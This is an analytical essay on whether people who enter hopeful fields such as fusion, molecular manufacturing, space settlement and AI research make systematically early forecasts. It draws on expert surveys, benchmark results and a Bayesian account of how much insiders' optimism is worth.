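Enthusiasts had started the space movement half a century earlier. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, was a teenager when a Boston newspaper's story of a Martian invasion caught his imagination, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *Are We Alone?*. Wernher von Braun joined a society of amateur rocket builders in Berlin about two years before the German army hired him. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued from such cases, in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), that spaceflight came from a social movement whose members persuaded governments to pay for it.

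These people clearly believed in spaceflight before they had jobs in it, since nobody was hiring spaceflight engineers when they started. Bainbridge's argument works less well for the Moon landing, which Kennedy chose because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union, but it does explain why people with the necessary skills were available by then.

Michael Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986) traces the growth of American space groups from the early 1970s, including the L5 Society, which merged with another group in 1987. Drexler had moved on to nanotechnology by then, but he is a poor example of a defector because he left for a goal he thought more promising. Members who stopped believing in orbital colonies had no post to resign from. They could let their subscriptions lapse, and few would have written an article about it.

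### The MIT study group and Marvin Minsky

Garfinkel was a student at MIT when the Nanotechnology Study Group started there. Its handouts showed gears and bearings made of atoms, but its members were computer scientists. He recalls that they never asked whether a particular device would work, because they assumed that if one design failed, another would succeed. They discussed what the machines would do to medicine and warfare, and what would happen if an army of them got out of control.

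Garfinkel thought computer scientists were especially open to Drexler's idea because they had grown up with programs that call themselves and computers that divide a task among thousands of processors, both of which resemble an assembler that copies itself. Drexler agreed that they were unusually interested but gave a more flattering reason. He wrote that chemists and physicists were best placed to criticize his proposals but, as scientists, tended to study what exists, whereas computer scientists thought like engineers and were used to technological revolutions.

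The two explanations are compatible. Under either, people's training determined whether the idea seemed natural to them before they had weighed the chemistry. This is selection on belief, though the belief came more from an analogy with computers than from hope. Garfinkel was unsympathetic to the movement, which he called a cult, but he had met its members, and Drexler did not dispute his description of who they were.

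Their professors included Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the field of artificial intelligence, who advised the Foresight Institute and signed Drexler's doctoral thesis. In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, Minsky (1995) writes that his interest in the subject began decades before Drexler's work. As a student, he and two friends imagined a machine shop that would build a copy a tenth of its size, which would build a smaller one, and so on until the tools reached the size of atoms. They were inspired partly by *Waldo*, a story by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein about remote-controlled hands. They expected each step to take about a decade and the whole project to take 80 years, ending around the 2030s.

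Minsky's is a rare case of a date that someone held before joining a field, although he reported it some 40 years later. It was later than most dates specialists gave in the 1990s. His reasons for liking nanotechnology had little to do with dates. He wrote that he was in love with it because it took him back to the construction toys of his childhood, whose parts always fitted. In the same talk he called the first assembler "surely only a matter of time" and compared its doubters to those who doubted artificial intelligence.

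### Fusion's insider critics

Lawrence Lidsky had worked on fusion for about 20 years when he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in October 1983. He was a professor of nuclear engineering, the founding editor of the *Journal of Fusion Energy* and a deputy to the director of MIT's fusion centre. According to MIT News' *Retired MIT Professor Lidsky dies; questioned fusion power research*, he went public because he "couldn't get an internal discussion going". He resigned from the centre shortly afterwards, probably because of his doubts.

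Lidsky (1983) accepted that researchers might achieve a burning plasma, but thought a practical reactor using deuterium and tritium faced enormous, probably insurmountable problems. The reaction releases fast neutrons, which damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. He argued that any such reactor would therefore be large, complex and unreliable, and that "no one will want it" even if it worked. He preferred longer-term research on fuels that release no neutrons, although nobody knew how to ignite them.

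The other well-known critics who had held senior posts in fusion followed a similar pattern.

| Critic | Position in fusion | When the criticism appeared | What the critic still favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Lidsky | Deputy to the director of MIT's fusion centre | 1983, while in post | Fuels without neutrons |
| Robert Hunter | Head of energy research at the Department of Energy | During the dispute that ended in his resignation | Fusion by inertial confinement, as in laser experiments |
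| Robert Hirsch | Director of the federal programme in the early 1970s | 1997, long after leaving | Smaller reactors with few or no neutrons |
| Robert Bussard | Hirsch's assistant director | 1997, long after leaving | Small designs developed by private companies |
| Daniel Jassby | Physicist at Princeton's fusion laboratory for 25 years | 2017, after retiring | No alternative design |

The first four objected more to the government's chosen design than to fusion itself. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* describes Hunter's resignation as the end of a year-long battle with advocates of magnetic confinement. Bussard wanted Congress to cut the fusion budget to zero and start again. He had earlier founded a company to build a small tokamak, and government reviewers then doubted that his designs could withstand their own magnetic forces. Critics like these may be as optimistic as the people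 they criticize, and some had rival projects to fund.

Only Jassby (2017), in *Fusion reactors*, attacked the general idea that fusion would be a perfect energy source. He wrote that retirement had allowed him to look at the enterprise more dispassionately. Some of his doubts may predate his retirement, since employees have a financial reason not to voice them.

### How the insiders replied

Fusion researchers answered many of these criticisms in detail. The longest reply, *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999), is by Stacey, a fusion engineer at Georgia Tech. Lidsky had estimated that the plasma and the layers around it would need a radius of at least 5 metres. Stacey thought better plasma performance had reduced this to 3 or 4 metres, which would cut the cross-section to between 36% and 64% of Lidsky's minimum. He also expected new steels and vanadium alloys to withstand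 the neutrons longer.

Stacey conceded that Lidsky's point about complexity remained open. As evidence that engineers could manage it, he cited ITER's design, which had taken about 1,500 person-years and had been approved by expert reviewers in four countries and an international panel. ITER's partners later adopted a smaller design, and the project's start has since slipped by 18 years. Stacey's own cost projections also partly supported Lidsky's case. He expected that by the middle of this century fusion electricity would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission reactors and twice as much as electricity from gas. He could fairly reply that these figures ignored the cost of carbon emissions, but a utility would need some such reason to buy a fusion plant.

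Lidsky complained that some colleagues had not wanted to know about the problems, whereas Stacey wrote that researchers had recognized them at the time. Both could be true if people understood the problems and left them for later. After Lidsky's death, Jeffrey Freidberg, the head of his old department, said that Lidsky's unwelcome messages had "stood the test of time". Obituaries tend to be generous, but Freidberg was praising criticism of his own field.

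Experts from neighbouring fields also joined the argument. In *Insurmountable Engineering Problems Seen as Ruling Out 'Fusion Power to the People'*, a set of letters in Physics Today from March 1997, two veterans of the fission industry and a materials scientist doubted that fusion could ever be practical. One of them, Chauncey Starr, recalled that early fission researchers had been similarly optimistic based on paper designs. Schmidt, Davidson and Holt, of the Princeton laboratory, replied that fusion's problems were real and large, but no larger than those of any other way to supply ten billion people with energy. Stacey answered Starr that a hard engineering programme could still succeed, and that the projected cost gap between fusion and fission had narrowed and could narrow further. Those projections also rested on conceptual designs, the kind of evidence that Starr said had misled the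 fission industry. Stacey also pointed out that Starr openly feared fusion would take money from fission.

Criticism from insiders could cost the field funding, so colleagues who agreed with Lidsky had reason to say so in private. Congress cut the fusion budget by 5% the year after his article. In 1994 renewable-energy groups cited him when they asked for deeper cuts, according to *Renewable Energy Groups Covet*, a report on their proposal.

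Cold fusion is an extreme case of this selection. Most physicists soon dismissed the 1989 claim that fusion had occurred in a tabletop experiment, and the remaining researchers held their own conferences. An article in Engineering & Science, a Caltech magazine, reported that they saw themselves as a community under siege and seldom criticized one another. In mainstream fusion, critics continued to publish and researchers replied to them, which makes the field's forecasts easier to check.

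### The Weinersmiths on Mars

The best-known recent change of mind about space settlement was that of two outsiders, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. They were sympathetic to settlement when they began their research for *A City on Mars* (2023), but concluded that people know too little about childbirth in low gravity, sealed ecosystems and the law of territory in space to attempt it soon. Their doubts arose during the research, before they had careers in the field to lose. Settlement advocates published critical replies.

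The Weinersmiths recommended decades of research followed by a large settlement, so they too disputed the date more than the goal. Their case suggests that sympathetic people can become more pessimistic by learning the details. It doesn't show how often this happens, because a couple who studied Mars and stayed hopeful would have written a more ordinary book that drew less attention.

### The certainty trough

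In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern that may explain some of these disagreements. The engineers who tested the guidance systems knew about the assumptions and awkward results behind the published figures, and were fairly uncertain. Officials committed to the missiles, who used the figures without producing them, were the most certain. People who opposed the missiles or favoured a rival weapon were the least certain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. He offered it as a sketch of what he had found, and had not measured it.

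Fusion fitted the pattern quite well in 1980, when the politicians who had adopted the programme were more confident about the schedule than the people running it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fusion* reported that researchers were increasingly optimistic about controlling the reaction but "not at all certain" that it would lead to economically attractive power. Stacey, who had taken part in an international review of the engineering, said that an awful lot of development remained but was "doable". That year Congress set a national goal of a demonstration plant around 2000.

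By 1999 Stacey was describing the opposite, with most scientists in the magnetic fusion programme seeing good prospects and decision-makers outside it tending to agree with the critics. This still fits the trough if those officials had become alienated from fusion, which would put them on the far side of the graph. But if Congress counts as committed whenever it is confident and as alienated whenever it is doubtful, no evidence could contradict the pattern. A fair test would require placing each group on the graph before looking at what it believes.

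How close people are to the evidence also depends on the problem. A plasma physicist produces knowledge about confinement but relies on other people's reports about reactor walls. Lidsky was a nuclear engineer, so he was closer to the evidence about the walls than the physicists around him. The physicists' lack of interest is what MacKenzie would expect from committed people one step away from the evidence.

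The chemists who build complicated molecules are the nearest equivalent to MacKenzie's engineers, since nobody makes molecular assemblers. These chemists were doubtful, while the computer scientists of the MIT group were sure. Drexler, who produced the designs, told his audiences to be "harshly critical" of anything labelled nanotechnology, including his own ideas, so he also seems to have been more cautious than some of his followers. But one chemist Garfinkel interviewed complained that his profession got too little public credit. If chemists were rivals for attention, they belong on the far side of the graph, where MacKenzie also expects doubt.

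MacKenzie's certainty trough and selection on belief can both occur in one field because they involve different comparisons. MacKenzie compares insiders with their supporters, who are at least as likely to be believers, while selection concerns how insiders differ from equally trained people who never joined. Hopeful students could enter fusion, learn how hard it is, and end up less certain than the minister who funds them but still more optimistic than other physicists.

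### Salaried staff and volunteers

Fusion employed thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians, many of whom could have joined for the salary or the physics. Lidsky alone supervised more than 80 graduate theses, and students often work on whatever their supervisor can fund. The L5 Society and the MIT study group offered no wages, so people had little reason to join unless the goal appealed to them. SETI had a few paid posts, but Tarter told Lightspeed in 2011 that most people would still regard it as a hobby.

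The earlier model predicts a smaller shift in forecasts where people join for wages, so fusion's record should look better than the volunteers'. The dates alone don't show this difference. In 1976, American planners allowed 22 years for a demonstration reactor, and the slogan "L5 in '95" allowed 20 for a space colony. The delay ratios in 2026 (time elapsed divided by time forecast) are 2.3 for the reactor and 2.6 for the colony. But these ratios don't account for how much work remains, and fusion researchers have at least achieved scientific gain, while nobody has begun to build a colony.

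People also left for different reasons. Raymond Fonck, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had worked on Princeton's tokamak, recalled in a quotation published by the university that many people lost their jobs in fusion and some left "out of disgust". Neither group necessarily doubted that fusion would work. Layoffs may remove hopeful and doubtful staff alike, which would leave the average forecast unchanged, whereas a volunteer who stops attending has usually lost interest or faith.

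A salary can also keep doubters in the field. Someone with a mortgage may go on designing magnets for a reactor he expects nobody to buy. An anonymous survey of the staff would count his opinion, but that opinion would seldom reach print. The insiders whose doubts the histories record were mostly people who could express them without risking their income: Lidsky was already a full professor and kept his chair after resigning from the centre, Hirsch had moved to other work, and Jassby had a pension.

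## Features that AI research shares with the four fields, and features it does not

AI research shares several features with fusion, molecular manufacturing, SETI and space settlement that make selection on belief likely. Some people join it because they expect success soon, its goal has no agreed definition, and its companies raise money by promising early results. But AI companies already sell unfinished versions of what they want to build, and forecasters can check many predictions within a year. Of the AI forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026 and proved wrong, most underestimated progress.

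### How AI Impacts arrived at "decades"

AI Impacts applies its selection argument twice, first to people entering AI research and then to AI researchers who go on to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match people across most kinds of thinking. AGI researchers' forecasts should therefore be too early by a wider margin than those of other AI researchers. AI Impacts puts the bias at "decades".

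The figure comes from public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the predictors into four groups and identifies the first year by which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
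| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher, who expected it 50 years earlier than the median person in the last group. AI Impacts treated these gaps as the most that selection could explain, because it knew of several causes that would push specialists towards early dates and few that would push them towards late ones. It attributed most of each gap to the smaller, more optimistic group. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements and were the target of about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, so it expected published dates to be decades too early.

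The 50-year gap rests on only six statements from people outside the field, and the predictions span at least 12 years. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, wrote that a colleague had sorted people quickly, mostly from his own knowledge, and had probably seen some of their predicted dates before. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that found little difference between computer scientists and other academics, but says it did not look into this further.

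Grace considered whether the shape of the distributions could distinguish selection bias from the planning fallacy and from real expertise. The planning fallacy might shorten every AI researcher's estimate by the same fraction, selection would leave mainly the early part of the researchers' curve, and expertise might produce a narrower band of dates. She found that all three would give similar graphs and roughly fit the data.

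About 85% of the AGI researchers (roughly 11 of 13) were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. In the earlier model, if one AI researcher in ten moves into AGI, selection alone would produce this share when the correlation between belief and entry is about 0.5, compared with the 0.3 assumed in the worked example. But with only 13 people, the true share could be anywhere from 55% to 98%, and the correlation from under 0.1 to over 0.7.

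A 1973 poll provides some evidence of a related bias, in who publishes predictions. The computer scientist Donald Michie asked experts in or near AI when machines would match an adult human, and they gave later dates than people who had published predictions on their own initiative. Stuart, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, made this comparison on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala and called the result a single data point. AI Impacts thinks this bias moves the median date by less than a decade. The comparison provides little evidence about who enters the field.

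### What later surveys found

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks them for the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the date as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth survey, gives 2042. Researchers answered that survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

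The expected date therefore moved 19 years closer over eight years, whereas expected dates in fusion before 2012 and in Musk's plans for Mars moved later.

Selection at entry cannot easily explain the 13-year jump in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They were only 14 months apart, too short a time for new recruits to replace most of the field. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the added venues gave similar answers to those from the original ones. Either researchers learned something from the systems released in that period, including ChatGPT, or the excitement around those systems influenced them.

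In 2015 Grace suggested that AGI researchers might know something that had not yet reached other people. The larger group has since moved towards them, as it should have if that were true. By late 2024, published AI researchers expected HLMI in 2042, nine years after the AGI researchers' old median of 2033. The comparison is rough, because the 2015 figures came from public statements with varying definitions. It also does not show that the AGI researchers were right, since 2033 is still in the future.

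Changes in question wording moved the forecast dates by 17 years in one case and 56 in another, compared with the 18-year gap between AI and AGI researchers' dates. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a stated probability, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by a stated year, which implied a 50% chance in 34 years. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, 56 years after the date for every task, although the two goals sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues could not explain this difference, which had also appeared in the earlier surveys.

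The surveys also show that background influences the dates experts forecast. In all three surveys up to 2023, experts who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. All had published in the same leading venues, so something other than knowledge of AI probably influenced their forecasts. Selection can cause a bias only if such influences exist.

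People at the companies building the most advanced systems may differ more. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably contains too few of them, because their employers now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

A survey of company staff would have the opposite problem. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objected to citing a survey of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers without a caveat, comparing it to polling specialists in the philosophy of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God.

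Portfolio reports that the heads of the leading AI companies expect much more progress than the median expert on a large panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Selection on belief would produce such a gap, but so could the leaders' need to attract investors and their access to systems before the public sees them. A fairer comparison would ask company staff and academics the same question anonymously in the same month.

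### AI and the four fields compared

The table summarizes seven features that affect how likely biased forecasts are and how easily anyone can find them out.

| Feature | Fusion | Molecular manufacturing | SETI | Space settlement | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reasons to join | Salary, physics, belief | Belief | Interest in the question | Belief for volunteers, salary for engineers | Salary for many, belief or fear for some |
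| Definition of the goal | Clear, though people confuse the stages | Disputed | Clear | Visit, base or settlement | Many definitions, with dates decades apart |
| Money raised on promises | Public budgets, then investors | Little | Donations | Public budgets, then SpaceX | Investors, on a very large scale |
| Intermediate products that sell | Few | None from assemblers | None | Satellite launches | Yes, worth billions of dollars a year |
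| Scoring of forecasts | After decades | After decades | After decades, and only for dates | After decades | Yearly for benchmarks, not yet for the goal |
| Dependence on one large facility | High | None exists | A few telescopes | A few rockets | Low |
| Existence proof in nature | Stars | Enzymes and ribosomes | One civilization, ours | None | The human brain |

In 2015 AI Impacts could still treat AGI researchers as a small subfield. Grace and colleagues now list OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that aim to create general human-level or transformative AI. An engineer can therefore join an AGI company for the salary, the colleagues or the computers, without having an opinion about when it will succeed. This should weaken selection bias among ordinary staff, as it probably did in the large fusion laboratories, but not among founders.

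AI also attracts people who expect early success and fear it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who answered a survey that the website AI Digest advertised to its followers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Selection on belief is a better explanation for their early dates than wishful thinking. Someone who thinks dangerous machines are ten years away has more reason to work on making them safe than someone who thinks they are a century away.

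Disagreement matters too, because selection has more effect where opinions vary more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a panel on which a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. The review also repeats AI Impacts' warning about selection.

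**Definitions.** People use "AGI", like "nanotechnology", for goals that differ enormously in difficulty, as these forecasts show.

| Goal | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI", which passes a two-hour test of seeming human and three other tests | Tournament, 2022 | 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters) |
| Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect | The tournament's superforecasters, a few months later | 13% chance by 2070 |
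| HLMI, machines better and cheaper at every task | Published AI researchers, 2024 | 2042 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Published AI researchers, 2024 | 2098 |
| AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 22% say it already exists |

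Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions in earlier tournaments. Hadshar (2023) reports the 2022 results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and notes that the participants' views appear inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

The last row is from a poll by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 44% of respondents expected AGI within five years, so two thirds thought it either existed or was close. The poll was small, and the article does not describe how Cybernews found its respondents. If a company announces AGI in 2028, a forecaster who named that year could claim success under one of these definitions, while a critic could point to another that the system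 does not meet.

AI companies, like private fusion companies, depend on investors' hopes, so a founder who needs more funding has a reason to predict early success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* puts the value of the leading AI companies in late 2025 at $14.2 million per employee. Some of the panel's forecasters attributed the high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble.

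But AI companies also earn money from customers, who care about what a product can do now. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later. No fusion company sells electricity, and nobody has bought anything made by a molecular assembler. AI sales do not show that AGI is near, since people may pay for a useful tool that never leads to AGI, but they can help fund research if investors lose interest. The errors about demand that ended the Mars plans are therefore less likely in AI, at least for products short of AGI.

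**Facilities.** A delay at ITER or the National Ignition Facility sets back a whole branch of fusion research. AI does not depend on single facilities in this way. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of 100 megawatts or more had a combined capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. That could mean as many as 360 sites, although many do work other than AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects 92 gigawatts by 2030. Several companies are pursuing the same goal with separate equipment, so one late building will not stop the field. However, a loss of confidence among investors could affect all the companies at once.

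The human brain shows that matter can be intelligent, which is why few researchers think AGI is impossible. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% said nobody could build it. Leaving out people who answer "never" therefore hides less of the gap between specialists and everyone else than it did for molecular assemblers.

An existence proof, however, gives little indication of when a technology will arrive. Stars show that fusion is possible, but they hold their fuel together by gravity, a method that no laboratory can copy. Enzymes did not settle the argument between Drexler and Smalley over whether molecular assemblers could be built. The brain might be an equally poor guide to building AI on computer chips. But current AI systems already do some of what a brain does, whereas molecular manufacturing had no comparable systems in the 1990s.

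### Forecasts that have come due

In AI, unlike in the four fields, researchers regularly ask for forecasts about the next year or two and publish how accurate the forecasts were. Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing AI systems.

| What people forecast | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Achieved in July 2025 |
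| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, in 2025 | About the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software, in 2025 | About the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security, in 2025 | About the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies in 2025 | About the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming, in 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
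| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | April and May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scores 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. On four AI questions, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the experts by less.

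Forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

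The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, as selection on belief would predict. Their optimism made their forecasts more accurate in AI, as NASA's did before the Moon landing, but less accurate in climate technology. Carbon capture is more like fusion and space settlement than AI is, because it needs large machines that few customers have a reason to buy. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend and required no opinion about the goal.

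The four forecasts for 2025 came from the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey. Despite their optimism about the long term, they were nearly right on FrontierMath and expected only about half the actual revenue. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could be due to chance.

The group clearly overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test may explain why. Epoch AI first doubted this because earlier checks had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. Its later page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might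 have scored only about 84%.

The small number of problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) weakens its evidence that experts underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher.

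The rise on FrontierMath was larger, and forecasters expected it. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 2% when the AI Digest survey began to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7% at the end of 2025, almost exactly the median forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) supplies the last row of the table. During the survey, in April and May 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR, which makes the measurement, found that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, covering about 84% of the expected gain with more than seven months left in the year.

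In the same 2026 survey, experts expected AGI slightly later than superforecasters did, in 2050 rather than 2047. In 2022 the experts had given the earlier date for "advanced AI", 2046 against the superforecasters' 2060. The two questions are different, but the superforecasters' date became 13 years earlier even though the newer definition appears harder to meet. Both dates in the 2026 survey are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% makes the experts' date later, about 2057.

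This result is evidence against a strong selection effect among the panel's experts, but most of them may not be insiders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a mix of computer scientists, economists and technologists. Economists who study AI's effects on jobs are adjacent experts who did not need to believe in AGI to choose their careers.

### Where progress has been slower

Success on benchmarks may be weak evidence of progress toward AGI. In fusion, the triple product rose a thousandfold while most of the engineering for a power plant remained undone. Researchers found no reliable link in the 2022 tournament between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that nobody has a track record on AGI, however much they know about AI systems. In the 1964 RAND study, the automation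 panel expected a machine to score above 150 on IQ tests by 1990, but few people would now treat such a score as proof of AGI.

AI researchers have also been too hopeful about specific tasks. The 2016 survey asked when machines would be able to do each of 18 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers had moved 15 of the 18 dates later, even as their date for HLMI came closer. This resembles the slipping dates in fusion, although some researchers may have judged a task more strictly once systems could nearly do it.

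The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the project registers its forecasts in advance and compares them with what happens. The project graded its own scenario and found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. People with some of the earliest published dates were therefore too optimistic about the short term, but they expected such fast progress that the actual pace could fall short of the scenario and still surprise most other forecasters.

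Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that leading systems match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. They lag at learning from video, multi-step planning and telling the time, and robots still have far to go with household work. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so a forecaster who extrapolates from programming could make the same mistake as someone who judged fusion by its plasma physics. Respondents to the Cybernews poll seem aware of this. Most expected AGI within five years or thought it already existed, but 52% also said that reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

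AI's economic effects are uneven. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a third of organizations expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. Large job losses have not yet appeared in overall employment data. Their absence could mean that AI is less useful than its benchmark scores imply, or that employers are slow to reorganize around it. Experts in the German and Austrian technology surveys underestimated this kind of organizational delay most, and AI insiders may be making the same mistake.

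## What the four fields can say about discounting AI insiders

The missed dates in the four older fields are a reason to give AI insiders' optimism little weight, but they don't show how many years to add to an insider's forecast. The length of past delays depends on which forecast one picks, and much of the delay had nothing to do with who joined the field. The four fields are also a biased sample, because people remember them largely for not having succeeded yet.

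### Stretching a date by past delays

The simplest correction would be to multiply the time an AI insider predicts by the delay ratio of earlier forecasts. RAND's 1964 median date for fusion power, for example, has a delay ratio of 62/22, or 2.8. The table applies this ratio and four others to an imaginary insider's 2026 forecast that AGI is ten years away.

| Earlier forecast | Years allowed | Years elapsed by 2026 | Delay ratio | The insider's 2036 becomes |
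|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power, RAND median, 1964 | 22 | 62 | 2.8 | 2054 |
| Permanent lunar base, RAND space panel, 1964 | 20 | 62 | 3.1 | 2057 |
| Molecular assembler, mean of Wired's five experts, 1995 | 16 | 31 | 1.9 | 2045 |
| Molecular assembler, Smalley, 1995 | 5 | 31 | 6.2 | 2088 |
| Molecular assembler, Brenner, 1995 | 30 | 31 | 1.0 | 2036 |

The stretched dates run from 2036 to 2088, and both extremes come from the same magazine article. A reader can get a large correction by choosing Smalley or none by choosing Brenner.

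All five ratios are still lower bounds. If the first fusion plant starts in 2040, the final ratio for the 1964 forecast will be 3.5. A final ratio can also be below 1. In 1960, advisers told Eisenhower that nobody could land on the Moon until after 1975, and the ratio for that forecast was 0.6 or less.

The correction also depends on when someone calculates it. The fusion ratio was 2.0 in 2008, which would have turned the insider's ten years into 20 instead of 28. Each year without a fusion plant therefore moves the corrected AI date later by almost half a year, even if nothing has changed in AI.

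The ratio also combines every cause of delay, including Congress withholding money from fusion, difficult materials, and planners underestimating their own projects. In the earlier model, a correlation of 0.3 between belief and entry reduced a field's typical estimate from 40 years to 28. Correcting for that would multiply insiders' estimates by about 1.4, and three such corrections would have to be multiplied together to reach 2.8.

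Some of the ratios don't describe insiders, since few members of RAND's science panel can have worked on fusion and three of Wired's five experts were from adjacent fields.

### How much "soon" is worth

A better approach is to ask how often enthusiasts say their goal is near when it isn't. If they say "soon" whether or not it is true, their saying so is little evidence that the goal is near.

Suppose 20 of 100 fields are close to their goal. Enthusiasts say "soon" in 18 of those 20 fields (90%) and in 48 of the other 80 (60%). Of the 66 fields where enthusiasts say "soon," only 18, or 27%, are close. Their testimony therefore raises the probability that a field is close from 20% to 27%.

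Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single field:

odds after hearing "soon" = odds before × P("soon" if near) / P("soon" if not near)

The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 27%.

Testimony with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and it counts against a claim only if the ratio is below 1. A listener who started at 20% therefore has no reason to drop to 10% because believers are excited, unless enthusiasts promise more when their prospects are worse, as the founder of a company running out of money might.

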